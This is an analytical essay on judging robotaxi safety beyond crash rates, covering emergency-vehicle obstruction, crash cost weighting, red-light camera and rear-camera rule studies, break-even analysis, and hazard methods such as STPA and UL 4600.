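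The national death rate is a poor benchmark for these crashes because it counts deaths instead of vehicles involved and includes freeways. The IIHS data provide a better one. On the roads in that study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If the San Francisco and Arizona crashes were Waymo's only two, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. That suggests Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes, but the evidence falls just short of the usual 5 percent standard. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but this is much weaker evidence because human drivers would have had a one in three chance of the same result.

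The evidence on serious injuries is far stronger, and deaths usually come from the same kinds of crashes, so Waymo's cars probably do prevent deaths. But a computer can fail in ways that people do not, which weakens this inference. At Texas City, a good injury rate was poor evidence about the risk of an explosion. Similarly, years of mild collisions would not reveal a software fault that appeared only in unusual conditions and affected every car at once. Companies also keep changing their software and moving into new places, so some of the miles in the total were driven with older software and in a smaller set of places.

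### Blocked ambulances and stranded cars

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to companies developing automated vehicles to warn them about a pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Later that month, it said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) argues that those standards should test how a car behaves when a police officer waves it through a red light or an ambulance needs it to clear a junction.

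Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, collect recent cases in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026). In Austin, a Waymo held up an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting until a police officer climbed in and moved the car. Crash records can include a conflict like this only if the vehicles touch. The Los Angeles Times found that two of Waymo's 186 crashes in Los Angeles County so far this year involved a first responder's vehicle. In one crash in the county, an emergency vehicle hit a Waymo that had pulled over to let it pass.

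By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged 55 reports that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. The count is a minimum, because crews busy at a fire may not report every incident. It also doesn't show whether robotaxis are worse than human drivers, because nobody keeps a similar log of people who block fire engines. The important difference may be that a firefighter can tell a human driver to move.

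It is also hard to show that a delay hurt anyone. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes an injured pedestrian in San Francisco who died shortly after reaching hospital. According to a fire department memo, two stalled Cruise cars delayed the ambulance. Cruise denied that its cars had blocked it, and the department later said its chief had not attributed the death to the cars. Two emergency physicians said a one-minute delay would probably have made no difference.

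The physicians may well be right about that patient, but the same reasoning can't rule out deaths across a whole city. If a one-minute delay raises an emergency patient's chance of dying by half a percentage point, 200 such delays would cause one death on average. Yet in each case a doctor could correctly say that the delay probably made no difference. Measuring the harm requires a count of delays and an estimate of how much each minute raises the risk of death.

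Strandings can affect many cars at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos stopped in the street. The company later said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation, and that too many requests had come in at the same time. Yarin and Anand also mention robotaxis that ran out of charge around the 4 July fireworks at the city's Presidio and needed towing.

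Robotaxis share software and remote staff, so many can fail at once, possibly during a blackout or earthquake, when more ambulances are on the streets. People also drive badly when traffic lights fail, but they don't all stop for the same reason. One such evening barely changes an average over a year of driving. To measure these failures, an evaluator would need to record the largest number of cars stranded at one time and how long they stayed there.

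A California law whose main provisions took effect in July 2026 lets police send the company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. A count of these notices could include a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, but only if an officer sees it. The law also requires companies to keep a telephone line open for emergency workers and to move their cars out of areas that emergency officials close electronically.

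### Passengers with no driver

Besides driving, a taxi driver deals with problems involving passengers. Yarin and Anand report that in Waymo's first nine months in Austin, the company called the emergency services about 99 times for passengers who had passed out or could not get out of the car. In another case, teenagers hung out of the windows of a robotaxi, which kept driving. When something goes wrong, the car usually stops and contacts a support centre, which does little to help a passenger who is on a flooded street or being threatened by someone outside.

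The 99 calls are hard to interpret without knowing how many trips Waymo made in those months and how often human drivers make similar calls. Some of the passengers may have been asleep, and a human driver might have woken them without calling anyone. In those cases, ambulance crews made a wasted trip. But a call for an unconscious passenger could save a life, so fewer calls would not necessarily be better.

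Removing the driver also removes some harms that crash rates don't include. Drivers sometimes harass or assault passengers, and Yarin and Anand acknowledge that many riders, especially women, say they feel safer without a stranger at the wheel. They also argue that drivers provide informal protection by watching the street, and that a city loses some of it when robotaxis replace them. Their evidence is a burglar who used a Waymo as a getaway car. One burglary cannot show that crime has increased, and burglars have also escaped in cars with human drivers. There is better evidence that passengers need help than that streets are becoming more dangerous because fewer drivers are watching them.

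### Empty miles and trips that would have gone by bus

A crash rate per vehicle mile gives every mile the same weight, whether it replaces a drunk driver's drive home or adds a car to the road. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger, so its cars drive almost two miles for every mile they carry one.

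This matters most if passengers would otherwise have travelled by bus or train, which are much safer per passenger mile than cars. Suppose robotaxis drive two million miles to provide one million passenger miles. Suppose also that people who drive themselves travel alone, and that the buses and trains run whether or not these passengers are on them. For this case, the next table uses the IIHS rates for crashes and Waymo's figures for serious injuries.

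| | Robotaxis | If everyone had driven | If half had driven and half had taken a bus or train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes | 2.56 | 4.06 | 2.03 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

If every rider would otherwise have driven, robotaxis reduce both kinds of crash. If half would otherwise have taken public transport, the number of crashes rises by about a quarter, but serious crashes still fall by about four fifths. Off the Kuff's blog post *Are robotaxis actually safer than human drivers?* quotes a journalist's warning that extra driving could cancel out the benefit of a lower crash rate. On these figures, that could happen for minor crashes well before serious ones.

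The table still leaves out congestion and the effect on people who keep using the bus. If enough passengers switch to robotaxis, a transport agency may cut bus service, and those who can't afford a robotaxi will wait longer or stay at home. To measure these effects, a city would have to ask robotaxi passengers how they would otherwise have travelled and compare public transport use in districts with and without robotaxis.

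### Whether less total harm is enough

A common criterion for accepting automated vehicles is a positive risk balance, meaning they cause less total harm than comparable human driving. A German government ethics commission used the idea in 2017. Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen argue that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls a reduction in net statistical harm only a starting point.

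One of their reasons is that a lower total can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, and that automated vehicles doing the same driving would kill 30 of each. Total deaths fall from 100 to 60, so the risk balance is positive. But deaths rise by half among pedestrians, who never agreed to the added risk and may never ride in a robotaxi.

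Waymo's record does not show such a transfer between types of road user, since injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were each more than 80 percent below the human benchmark. A transfer could still occur within one of those groups. The company's headline figures do not separate children or wheelchair users from other pedestrians, and a system that detected most adults very well could improve the average while detecting a small group poorly. Blocked streets and noisy charging depots may also affect some neighbourhoods more than others.

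Koopman and Widen also object to using good averages to excuse bad conduct. A bus driver who has prevented several accidents still may not run a red light, and Koopman and Widen want computer drivers held to the same duty of care. If total risk were the only test, a company that knew its cars passed stopped school buses could delay the repair as long as its overall record stayed better than that of human drivers. That test is inadequate because it would not require the repair, even though the repair might cost little and save a child.

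Defenders of positive risk balance reasonably object that the stricter versions of this view, which allow no increase in risk for any group, might block a technology that saved far more people than it harmed. Human driving does not meet that standard either. It makes more sense to treat a transfer of risk as a reason to change the design or restrict where the cars operate, and to ban them only if neither works.

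In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. They might be wrong to judge crashes this way, but if he is right that they will, one strange and avoidable death could end a service that was saving lives. Cruise stopped its driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

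### The cost of waiting

The strongest case for deploying robotaxis quickly is that waiting would do much more harm. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, security expert Bruce Schneier quotes an opinion article by a neurosurgeon who compares robotaxis to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. The surgeon notes that more than 39,000 Americans died in motor vehicle crashes in one year.

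Waymo's figures imply about 20 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, and about 310 fewer injury crashes of any kind, for every 100 million miles that its cars drive in place of people. To justify delaying that much driving because of stranded cars, a regulator would need to believe that the strandings did comparable damage. Most of the recorded cases involve wasted time, and the best-known claim that a robotaxi contributed to a death by blocking an ambulance is doubtful.

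The argument has become stronger in 2026. Off the Kuff quotes the same journalist as saying that independent experts were unconvinced that robotaxis crashed less than people. The IIHS study has since provided independent evidence that Waymo's robotaxis do. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that they are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

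Many of the 39,000 deaths happen on rural roads and freeways or in bad weather, where Waymo has much less data or none, so faster expansion in a few mild cities could prevent only a small share of them soon. The estimate of 20 crashes also assumes that the new miles replace human driving and that the cars perform as well in new places as in old ones. If the cars carry no passengers for half of those miles, the benefit per 100 million miles is roughly half as large.

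The comparison with a medical trial also supports keeping better records. Doctors who stop a trial early because a drug works have still recorded its side effects, and they keep watching for rare ones after approval. Requiring robotaxi companies to report blocked emergency vehicles, strandings, calls for help and miles driven need not delay anyone's ride. With those reports, a city could find out whether a low crash rate had come with more delayed ambulances, and fix that problem while keeping the service that prevents the crashes.

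## Adding up harms of different kinds

A city has to compare two very different harms to decide whether avoiding crashes is worth delaying some ambulances. Road agencies have long faced a simpler version of this problem, because a safety measure can prevent one kind of crash and cause another. They usually assign each kind of crash a dollar cost and compare the totals.

### Red-light cameras

A red-light camera photographs cars that enter a junction after the light has turned red, so the authorities can fine their owners. Drivers who fear a fine are more likely to stop, which prevents side-on crashes with crossing traffic. But some brake so suddenly that the car behind hits them.

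The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) covers 132 camera sites in seven American cities and counties. Officials often put cameras where there have recently been many crashes, and such places tend to have fewer the next year even without a camera. To allow for this, the researchers estimated how many crashes each site would have had without a camera by combining its own crash record with a prediction based on similar junctions, a method called empirical Bayes.

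| | Expected without cameras | Recorded with cameras | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-on crashes | 1,542 | 1,163 | −379 |
| Rear-end crashes | 2,521 | 2,896 | +375 |
| Both types | 4,063 | 4,059 | −4 |
| Side-on crashes with a definite injury | 351 | 296 | −55 |
| Rear-end crashes with a definite injury | 131 | 163 | +32 |

With the cameras in place, side-on crashes fell by about 25 percent and rear-end crashes rose by about 15 percent. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the cameras had no effect.

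The researchers then gave each crash a cost. In 2001 dollars, an injury crash cost $64,468 if it was side-on and $53,659 if it was rear-end. With these weights, the cameras reduced the cost of crashes by $14.4 million, or about $39,000 per site per year. Leaving out damage-only crashes, because several places recorded them poorly, raises the gain to about $50,000. Most of the increase comes from ignoring the extra rear-end crashes that hurt nobody.

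The gain is modest and uneven. Side-on crashes fell by 40 percent in one place and not at all in another, while rear-end crashes rose by estimate in all seven places. In two places, the remaining side-on crashes seemed slightly more severe than before, and allowing for this would remove about $4 million of the benefit. Cameras helped most where side-on crashes were common relative to rear-end ones.

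Later research is less favourable to red light cameras. *Criminal Deterrence when There Are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2020) used 12 years of police records to study a camera programme that voters had ended in a referendum. The cameras had changed the mix of crashes, but the study found no evidence that they reduced crashes or injuries overall. Case Western Reserve University's *Red light cameras don't reduce traffic accidents or improve public safety* reports that, in an earlier version of the study based on Houston data, removing the cameras increased side-on crashes by 26 percent, while having them had increased other crashes by 18 percent.

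Both studies found that cameras reduce one kind of crash but increase another, and they disagree about whether this reduces harm overall. The Houston vote ended the whole programme at once, so the choice of which cameras to remove did not depend on an unusually good or bad year at any one junction. But Houston is one city, while the federal study covered seven places. Gallagher's view is consistent with both results. The American Economic Association reports that he thinks cameras could work at junctions where side-on crashes are frequent year after year, though he would rather redesign the junction. Texas banned the cameras in 2019.

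### How a crash gets its price

The Federal Highway Administration's *Crash Cost Estimates by Maximum Police-Reported Injury Severity Within Selected Crash Geometries* (2005) explains where the weights in the camera study came from. Analysts began with the average cost of each type of injury, classified by body part, whether a bone was broken or dislocated, and severity on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which trained medical coders use. Police reports use only five broad categories, so the analysts used crash files that rated the same victims both ways to calculate an average cost for each police category in 22 types of crash.

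The cost covers medical care, emergency services, damaged property, lost work and lost quality of life. Analysts call the total the comprehensive cost, and the total without lost quality of life the economic cost.

The analysts measured lost quality of life in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year of perfect health as 1 and death as 0. An injury that takes away a tenth of someone's health for 20 years is a loss of 2 QALYs. The analysts valued a QALY at $91,752, so this injury would add about $183,500 to the cost of the crash, or roughly a quarter less after they discounted future years at 3 percent.

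The $91,752 is the value of a statistical life divided by the number of years in a person's life. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and that each would pay $90 to remove it. Together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $9 million. This is a price for small risks spread over many people, and a family would not use it to decide how much to spend on saving a particular child.

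The National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* gives American averages for 2024.

| Outcome for one person | Economic cost | Comprehensive cost |
|---|---|---|
| Death | $2,050,000 | $14,393,000 |
| Disabling injury | $174,000 | $1,167,000 |
| Evident injury | $45,000 | $253,000 |
| Possible injury | $28,000 | $138,000 |
| No injury observed | $7,700 | $19,000 |

The choice between the two columns can reverse a decision. If a measure prevented one death but caused 90 possible injuries, it would do net harm by the economic figures and net good by the comprehensive ones. The Council recommends comprehensive costs for judging safety measures, because economic costs leave out people's wish to live longer and in better health.

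Even comprehensive costs are incomplete. The Federal Highway Administration's analysts left out lost schoolwork and most of the earnings that relatives and friends lose while caring for an injured person. They also assumed that a crash delays traffic only if police record it. The New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Social cost of road crashes and injuries reports* count similar costs: loss of life and life quality, lost productivity, vehicle damage, and medical and legal costs. A cost per crash cannot include the walk to school that parents no longer allow, because no crash happened. QALYs measure the victim's health, so they also leave out other people's grief.

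### The reversing-camera rule

In 2002, a father backing his SUV into the driveway ran over and killed his two-year-old son, Cameron Gulbransen. In the Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act of 2007, Congress told NHTSA to improve what drivers can see behind them. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) required all new light vehicles to show the driver an area 10 feet wide and 20 feet long behind the vehicle by May 2018, which in practice meant installing a camera.

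Light vehicles were killing about 210 people a year while reversing. To estimate how many of them a rear-view camera would save, NHTSA reviewed 50 real cases and judged that a perfect driver with a camera could have avoided 76 to 90 percent of them. Real drivers are less attentive, so the agency also ran tests in which an obstacle with a picture of a child on it appeared unexpectedly behind a reversing car. Drivers without a camera almost always hit it, and NHTSA estimated that drivers with one would avoid it 37 percent of the time. Multiplying the two estimates gives an effectiveness of 28 to 33 percent, or 58 to 69 lives saved a year once every vehicle has a camera. The estimated effectiveness was 8 percent for parking sensors and zero for extra mirrors.

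But NHTSA expected 73 percent of new vehicles to have cameras by 2018 even without the rule. It therefore credited the rule with preventing only 13 to 15 deaths and 1,125 to 1,332 injuries a year. The monetised benefits were $265 million to $396 million a year, and the costs were $546 million to $620 million. Costs exceeded monetised benefits by $161 million to $315 million, depending on the type of equipment and the discount rate.

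NHTSA argued that "a simple quantitative analysis is not sufficient" and gave four unpriced reasons for going ahead. Drivers often kill their own children in these crashes, and the agency thought the value of a statistical life did not capture that horror. Children under five made up 37 percent of the deaths, and some studies suggest that people value a child's life more highly than an adult's. Many other victims were elderly or disabled and could not easily protect themselves. Cameras also make parking easier.

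There is a good case for this reasoning. The value of a statistical life comes from what people pay to reduce small risks, mostly to themselves, so it probably doesn't cover the harm to a parent who has killed a child. An executive order allows agencies to consider values they cannot quantify, such as fairness and human dignity. Congress had also ordered NHTSA to act, and none of the cheaper devices worked.

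The objection is that such reasons set no limit on how much a rule can cost. NHTSA could have written the same paragraph about parents and children if the rule had cost $5 billion, and a reader could not have judged from it whether that was too much. Spending on one danger also leaves less money for others. After subtracting other benefits, the rule cost $15.9 million to $26.3 million for each life saved or equivalent number of injuries prevented. A measure that cost $9 million per life saved would save about two to three times as many people for the same money.

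Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, worked on the rule as head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In *Rear Visibility and Some Problems for Economic Analysis* (2019), he defends the rule but agrees that NHTSA should have said how large the unpriced benefits needed to be. He calls the lack of such a calculation "surprising and disappointing".

### Break-even analysis

The calculation he wanted is a break-even analysis, which finds how large an unmeasured benefit or cost must be to reverse a decision. If C is the monetised cost of a measure, B is its monetised benefit and Q is the number of units of an unpriced benefit, then each unit must be worth at least

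v* = (C − B) / Q

The analyst then has to judge whether v* is believable, which is often easier than estimating the true value.

For the camera rule, costs exceed priced benefits (C − B) by $161 million to $315 million a year. Without the rule, 27 percent of the 16 million new vehicles each year, or about 4.3 million, would have lacked a camera. If easier parking were the only unpriced benefit, it would have to be worth $37 to $73 per vehicle over the vehicle's life for the rule to break even. In its 2010 proposal, NHTSA calculated a similar break-even value of $65 to $79, but it did not repeat the calculation for the final rule.

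The argument about children depends on much larger numbers. About five of the 13 to 15 deaths prevented each year would be of children under five. To cover the shortfall, preventing each of those deaths would have to be worth roughly $29 million to $58 million more than the standard value. Sunstein cites preliminary work suggesting that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, which was $9 million above the standard figure at the time. That would add only about $45 million across the five deaths. The prospect of killing one's own child would justify some further premium, but nobody has estimated it. Convenience could cover the shortfall most easily, although NHTSA gave it the least attention of its four reasons.

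Sunstein values the convenience at $20 a year per car and multiplies it by eight million cars to get $160 million. Eight million is nearly twice the number of cars NHTSA thought the rule would affect. But he also counts only one year of use, whereas NHTSA's costs and benefits cover the life of the vehicle. At $20 a year, an owner would reach the break-even value in two to four years, so correcting both figures makes his argument stronger.

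A sceptic can ask why drivers who value cameras so highly would not buy them without a rule. Sunstein answers that people do not appreciate a camera until they have driven with one. In his 2019 survey of 403 Americans, about 56 percent said they would want at least $300 to buy a car without a camera. Fewer than 6 percent, almost all of whom had no camera, would accept $50 or less. That pattern fits his explanation, but it would also appear if people who saw little value in cameras had chosen not to buy them. People also tend to ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. A better test would be to survey the same drivers before and after they switched to a car with a camera.

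The Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-4 gives US federal agencies guidance on this kind of analysis. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the Office revised the circular in 2023, then withdrew the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. The 2003 circular recommends break-even analysis (also called threshold analysis) when unquantified effects are likely to be important. It is less clear how much the guidance now affects decisions. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi write in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (2026) that the administration has told agencies to repeal or cut back rules that no statute requires, whatever their benefits and costs.

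### How much obstruction would cancel the robotaxi gain

The same method works when the unpriced effect is a cost. In the IIHS comparison, driverless Waymos had 2.78 fewer police-reportable crashes per million miles than human drivers. If c is the average cost of an avoided crash and h is the cost of one obstruction, the number of extra obstructions per million miles that would cancel the gain is

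N* = 2.78c / h

Both costs have to be assumed here, though the National Safety Council's figures help estimate c. If every avoided crash would have damaged two vehicles, at $6,600 each, and hurt nobody, c is $13,200 and the gain is about $37,000 per million miles. If 30 in every 100 avoided crashes would instead have caused one possible injury, c is about $51,000 and the gain is $141,000. If another 7 in 100 would have caused a disabling injury, which is roughly what Waymo's figures imply, c is about $131,000 and the gain is $365,000.

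The value of h is much less certain. For an ordinary blocked lane, assume that 20 people each lose five minutes and that their time is worth $20 an hour, which makes h about $33. For an ambulance, assume that a one-minute delay raises a critically ill patient's chance of dying by half a percentage point. At $14.4 million per death, that minute costs about $72,000. If one patient in ten is critically ill and the delay does not harm the others, the average cost per patient is about $7,200.

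The table shows how many extra obstructions per million miles would cancel the gain.

| Assumed outcome of avoided crashes | Blocked lane ($33) | Ambulance delayed one minute, 1 in 10 patients critical ($7,200) | Ambulance delayed one minute, all patients critical ($72,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 1,100 | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| 30% cause a possible injury | 4,200 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 30% possible injury, 7% disabling injury | 11,000 | 51 | 5.1 |

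Ordinary blocked lanes are very unlikely to cancel the gain. In the middle row, a robotaxi would have to block a lane about every 240 miles to do so, and residents would surely notice. Ambulance delays could matter at much lower rates. Over Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles, the lowest figure in the table equals about 140 one-minute delays. San Francisco's fire department logged 55 cases of interference in part of 2023, though not all involved an ambulance or a Waymo.

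That lowest figure combines two unlikely assumptions. Waymo's cars have avoided many injuries as well as dents, and most ambulance patients are not close to death. Under the middle assumptions for both, it would take about 5,300 extra delays over the same mileage. Nothing on record suggests there have been close to that many, but no public count would reliably show them.

The answer depends far more on the assumed harms than on the uncertainty in the crash rate. The confidence interval for Waymo's advantage is about 2.4 to 3.0 avoided crashes per million miles, which changes every figure by about an eighth. Changing the assumptions about injuries and patients changes the ambulance figures by a factor of 100. Records of how long emergency vehicles waited and how ill their patients were would therefore do more to settle the question than more miles of driving.

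If empty miles mean that robotaxis drive two miles to replace one mile of human driving, the advantage falls from 2.78 to 0.75 crashes per million robotaxi miles, and the figures in the first two rows fall by almost three quarters. Other adjustments favour robotaxis. Human drivers block ambulances too, so only the extra delays should count. The Council's costs also leave out the traffic delays that crashes cause.

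### Who is behind the total

A total in dollars can hide a transfer of risk, just as a total of deaths can. At the middle figure of 20 ambulance delays per million miles, the gain and loss from robotaxis would be equal. But if most of the delays happened near one charging depot, the people living there would bear most of the loss, while road users across the city would benefit from fewer crashes.

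Red-light cameras raise a similar problem. Some of the people hurt in the extra rear-end crashes had stopped at a red light, as the law requires. The weighted total subtracts the harm to them from the harm prevented to people whom a red-light runner would have hit. That exchange may be reasonable, but a city that sees only the $39,000 gain per site will not know it is accepting injuries to some people to prevent injuries to others.

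The weights can also be higher for some victims than for others. The Federal Highway Administration's analysts calculated lost work from average earnings by age and sex, so a type of crash that mostly injured pensioners would tend to have a lower estimated cost than one that injured people in mid-career. Using the same value of a statistical life for everyone limits this effect but does not remove it. An evaluator can show these differences by publishing the number of people harmed in each group next to the total cost.

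## How to find harms that no one is counting

An evaluator can weigh a delayed ambulance against a dented car only if someone has recorded both. Engineers and statisticians have developed ways to look for harms missing from the record. Some apply before a system goes into service, when there is nothing to count yet. Others compare records from the first months or years of operation.

### Listing losses before choosing metrics

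System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis, starts with the people a system could affect, whereas evaluators often start with the data they have and choose a metric to fit. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, tell analysts to identify these stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and turn each answer into a loss to prevent. A loss can be anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable, even if it depends partly on things the designer doesn't control.

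A robotaxi company that asks only its passengers which harms matter to them will probably list crash injuries and miss the harm to a resident whose ambulance is delayed during a heart attack. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to write down any losses they exclude, so if the company chose to leave out delayed ambulances, a regulator could see that and ask why.

The list of losses depends heavily on whom the analysts ask. Leveson and Thomas allow managers, regulators or customers to define the losses, but all of them may overlook a patient waiting for an ambulance. An evaluator therefore also has to ask people the company does not serve, such as ambulance crews and the neighbours of a charging depot.

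Analysts next identify hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. "A robotaxi obstructs an emergency vehicle" is a hazard because the company can do something about it and in the worst case a patient would die. Being stationary is not a hazard in itself, since taxis have to stop to pick people up. Analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "a robotaxi must not obstruct an emergency vehicle." They can add a second constraint, that the company must detect and clear any obstruction, in case the first one fails.

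### Tracing one unsafe action

Analysts next draw the system as a set of control loops, in which controllers send commands and receive feedback. A robotaxi's driving software controls the brakes and steering and gets feedback from cameras and microphones. Remote workers can send the software instructions. A firefighter in the street can wave at the car, but the software may not recognise the gesture. In that case, the diagram has no line from her to the brakes, and drawing it may be enough to reveal the problem.

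For each command, analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. The table applies them to the command to stop.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | The car drives into the path of a fire engine that is crossing on a red light |
| The software gives it | The car stops in the only lane an ambulance can use |
| The software gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car stops before it has cleared the junction |
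| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The car stays where it is after a crew needs it to move |

Leveson and Thomas want each entry to name the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. For example, "The vehicle stops where stopping blocks an ambulance" becomes "the driving software gives the stop command while an ambulance needs the lane and cannot pass, so the car obstructs an emergency vehicle". The context has to describe the actual situation on the road, because an analyst who writes "when the software has not heard the siren" names only one possible cause and might not look for others.

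The last step is to work backwards to the causes. A building might muffle the siren, so the software treats the road behind as clear. The software might be programmed to stop whenever it is unsure, regardless of what that blocks. A remote worker who can see only the road ahead might tell the car to wait. Or the worker might tell it to move, but the command never arrives because the phone network is overloaded. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a line of stranded robotaxis in San Francisco that was blamed on a network overloaded by a nearby concert.

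Traditional hazard analysis concentrates on failures, so it can miss harms that occur when every part works as designed, such as when a car stops because its rules tell it to. Leveson and Thomas give an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. On the ferries, the cars moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled them. The devices had worked as designed and nobody had crashed, but the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

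STPA produces a list of constraints and a set of causes to design against. Analysts can use both to decide what to measure, such as how long emergency vehicles wait for robotaxis and how long a car takes to move after a crew asks. STPA does not estimate how often these failures will happen. Because it considers the worst case, analysts must keep an unsafe action on the list even if remote staff are supposed to deal with it. Control diagrams also don't usually show physical distances, so analysts have to remember that an ambulance can pass a stopped car on a wide avenue but not in an alley.

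Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed or promote the method and give few details of the comparisons. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports a more cautious test, in which 21 students at the University of Stuttgart identified safety requirements for software using STPA, fault tree analysis, and failure modes and effects analysis. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident through the events that could combine to cause it, while failure modes and effects analysis examines how each component could fail. STPA was the most effective but took the most time, which contradicts the claim about cost. The students were beginners looking for software requirements, so the experiment does not show that experts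 using STPA would find more harm to people outside a system.

### Prompts from other people's experience

An analyst who starts without a list of known problems may overlook some that others have already met. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, provides long lists of prompts to help prevent this. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a given use in a given environment. The prompts list unusual conditions that the argument should cover. They also cover method, and one highly recommended prompt is to add up the vehicle's risks instead of judging each hazard separately.

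For a robotaxi, an evaluator could make a similar list from the incidents that Koopman and Widen collect. The list would cover what the car does when it meets emergency-scene tape, fallen power lines, wet concrete, an articulated bus, or a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. The developer would have to provide evidence for each item or explain why the item doesn't apply.

How much a safety case has to cover depends on how harm and loss are defined. ISO 26262, another standard for road vehicles, defines harm as physical injury and a hazard as a source of harm from malfunctioning behaviour. A robotaxi that works as designed when it stops in front of an ambulance therefore presents no hazard under ISO 26262. UL 4600 is broader, because it counts damage to property and the environment as losses and does not require a malfunction, but a delay that injures nobody still fits poorly.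 Koopman and Widen propose expanding the definition of loss to include harmful effects on society, and the definition of risk to include patterns of losses. Under their definitions, a hundred short delays in one neighbourhood could matter even if no single delay did.

Prompts can only contain what the people who write them have heard of or imagined. A developer can also give each one only a quick answer. Koopman and Widen warn that companies focused on compliance have a strong incentive to read definitions in whatever way makes compliance cheapest. An outside reviewer can challenge weak answers, but only if the company lets them see the safety case.

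The number of rare hazards is a more basic problem. Suppose a fleet faces 10,000 different hazards, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The fleet will meet one of them about every 10,000 miles. Yet a test programme of 10 million miles would reveal only about 950 of the 10,000, so most of the hazards the fleet met in service would be new to the developer.

### Matching a claim to its evidence

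Once evaluators have listed the losses, they need metrics that can support the claims people will make about those losses. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) proposes an "evaluation contract", in which an evaluator begins with a claim that compares two systems, then specifies six things that have to match it. The table applies the contract to the claim that robotaxis obstruct emergency vehicles less often than human drivers do.

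| Element | What the evaluator might specify |
|---|---|
| Capability | Keeping out of the way of emergency vehicles |
| Outcome | An emergency vehicle waits more than ten seconds for a car |
| Exposure | Encounters with emergency vehicles on urgent calls |
| Domain | Named districts, during the robotaxis' operating hours |
| Data source | Location trackers and cameras in emergency vehicles |
| Comparator | Human-driven cars that the same emergency vehicles meet |

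Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's count of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews rose from 55 to 74. The count records an outcome and has a known data source, but it lacks a measure of exposure and a comparator, so the rise does not show that the problem was getting worse.

Lin and colleagues recommend deciding what to record before deployment, because some information is impossible to recover later. For example, if an ambulance service keeps its tracker data for only 30 days, nobody can use it to investigate last year's delays. Lin and colleagues call their proposal conceptual and do not test it, so there is no evidence yet that evaluators who use it reach better conclusions.

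*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives more detailed advice on the narrower task of comparing the crash rates of automated vehicles already on the road with a benchmark. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The fifteen recommendations cover a study's quality, its openness and the interpretation of its results. They include matching the kinds of road in the two groups, preferring assumptions that make the automated vehicles look less safe, and being careful about using minor crashes to draw conclusions about severe ones.

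One recommendation is to avoid comparing crashes with vehicle involvements, which is an easy mistake to make. A crash between two cars counts as one crash but two involvements, so the involvement rate is higher than the crash rate, by a factor of about 1.8 in the United States. Suppose that human drivers have 2.0 crashes, or 3.6 involvements, per million miles, and that a robotaxi fleet has 2.7 involvements over the same distance. The fleet's involvement rate is 25 percent lower than that of human drivers, but a researcher who compared 2.7 with 2.0 would report that it was 35 percent higher.

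The contract and the checklist are good at preventing false comparisons, but neither is designed to find overlooked harms. The contract applies to claims that somebody wants to make, so a company that claims only to have fewer crashes could satisfy all six elements without mentioning ambulances. The RAVE checklist covers only crash rates. It includes an item on explaining why a study leaves out other outcomes, but that item is "recommended", which Scanlon and colleagues define as something researchers could do, rather than "required", which means they should.

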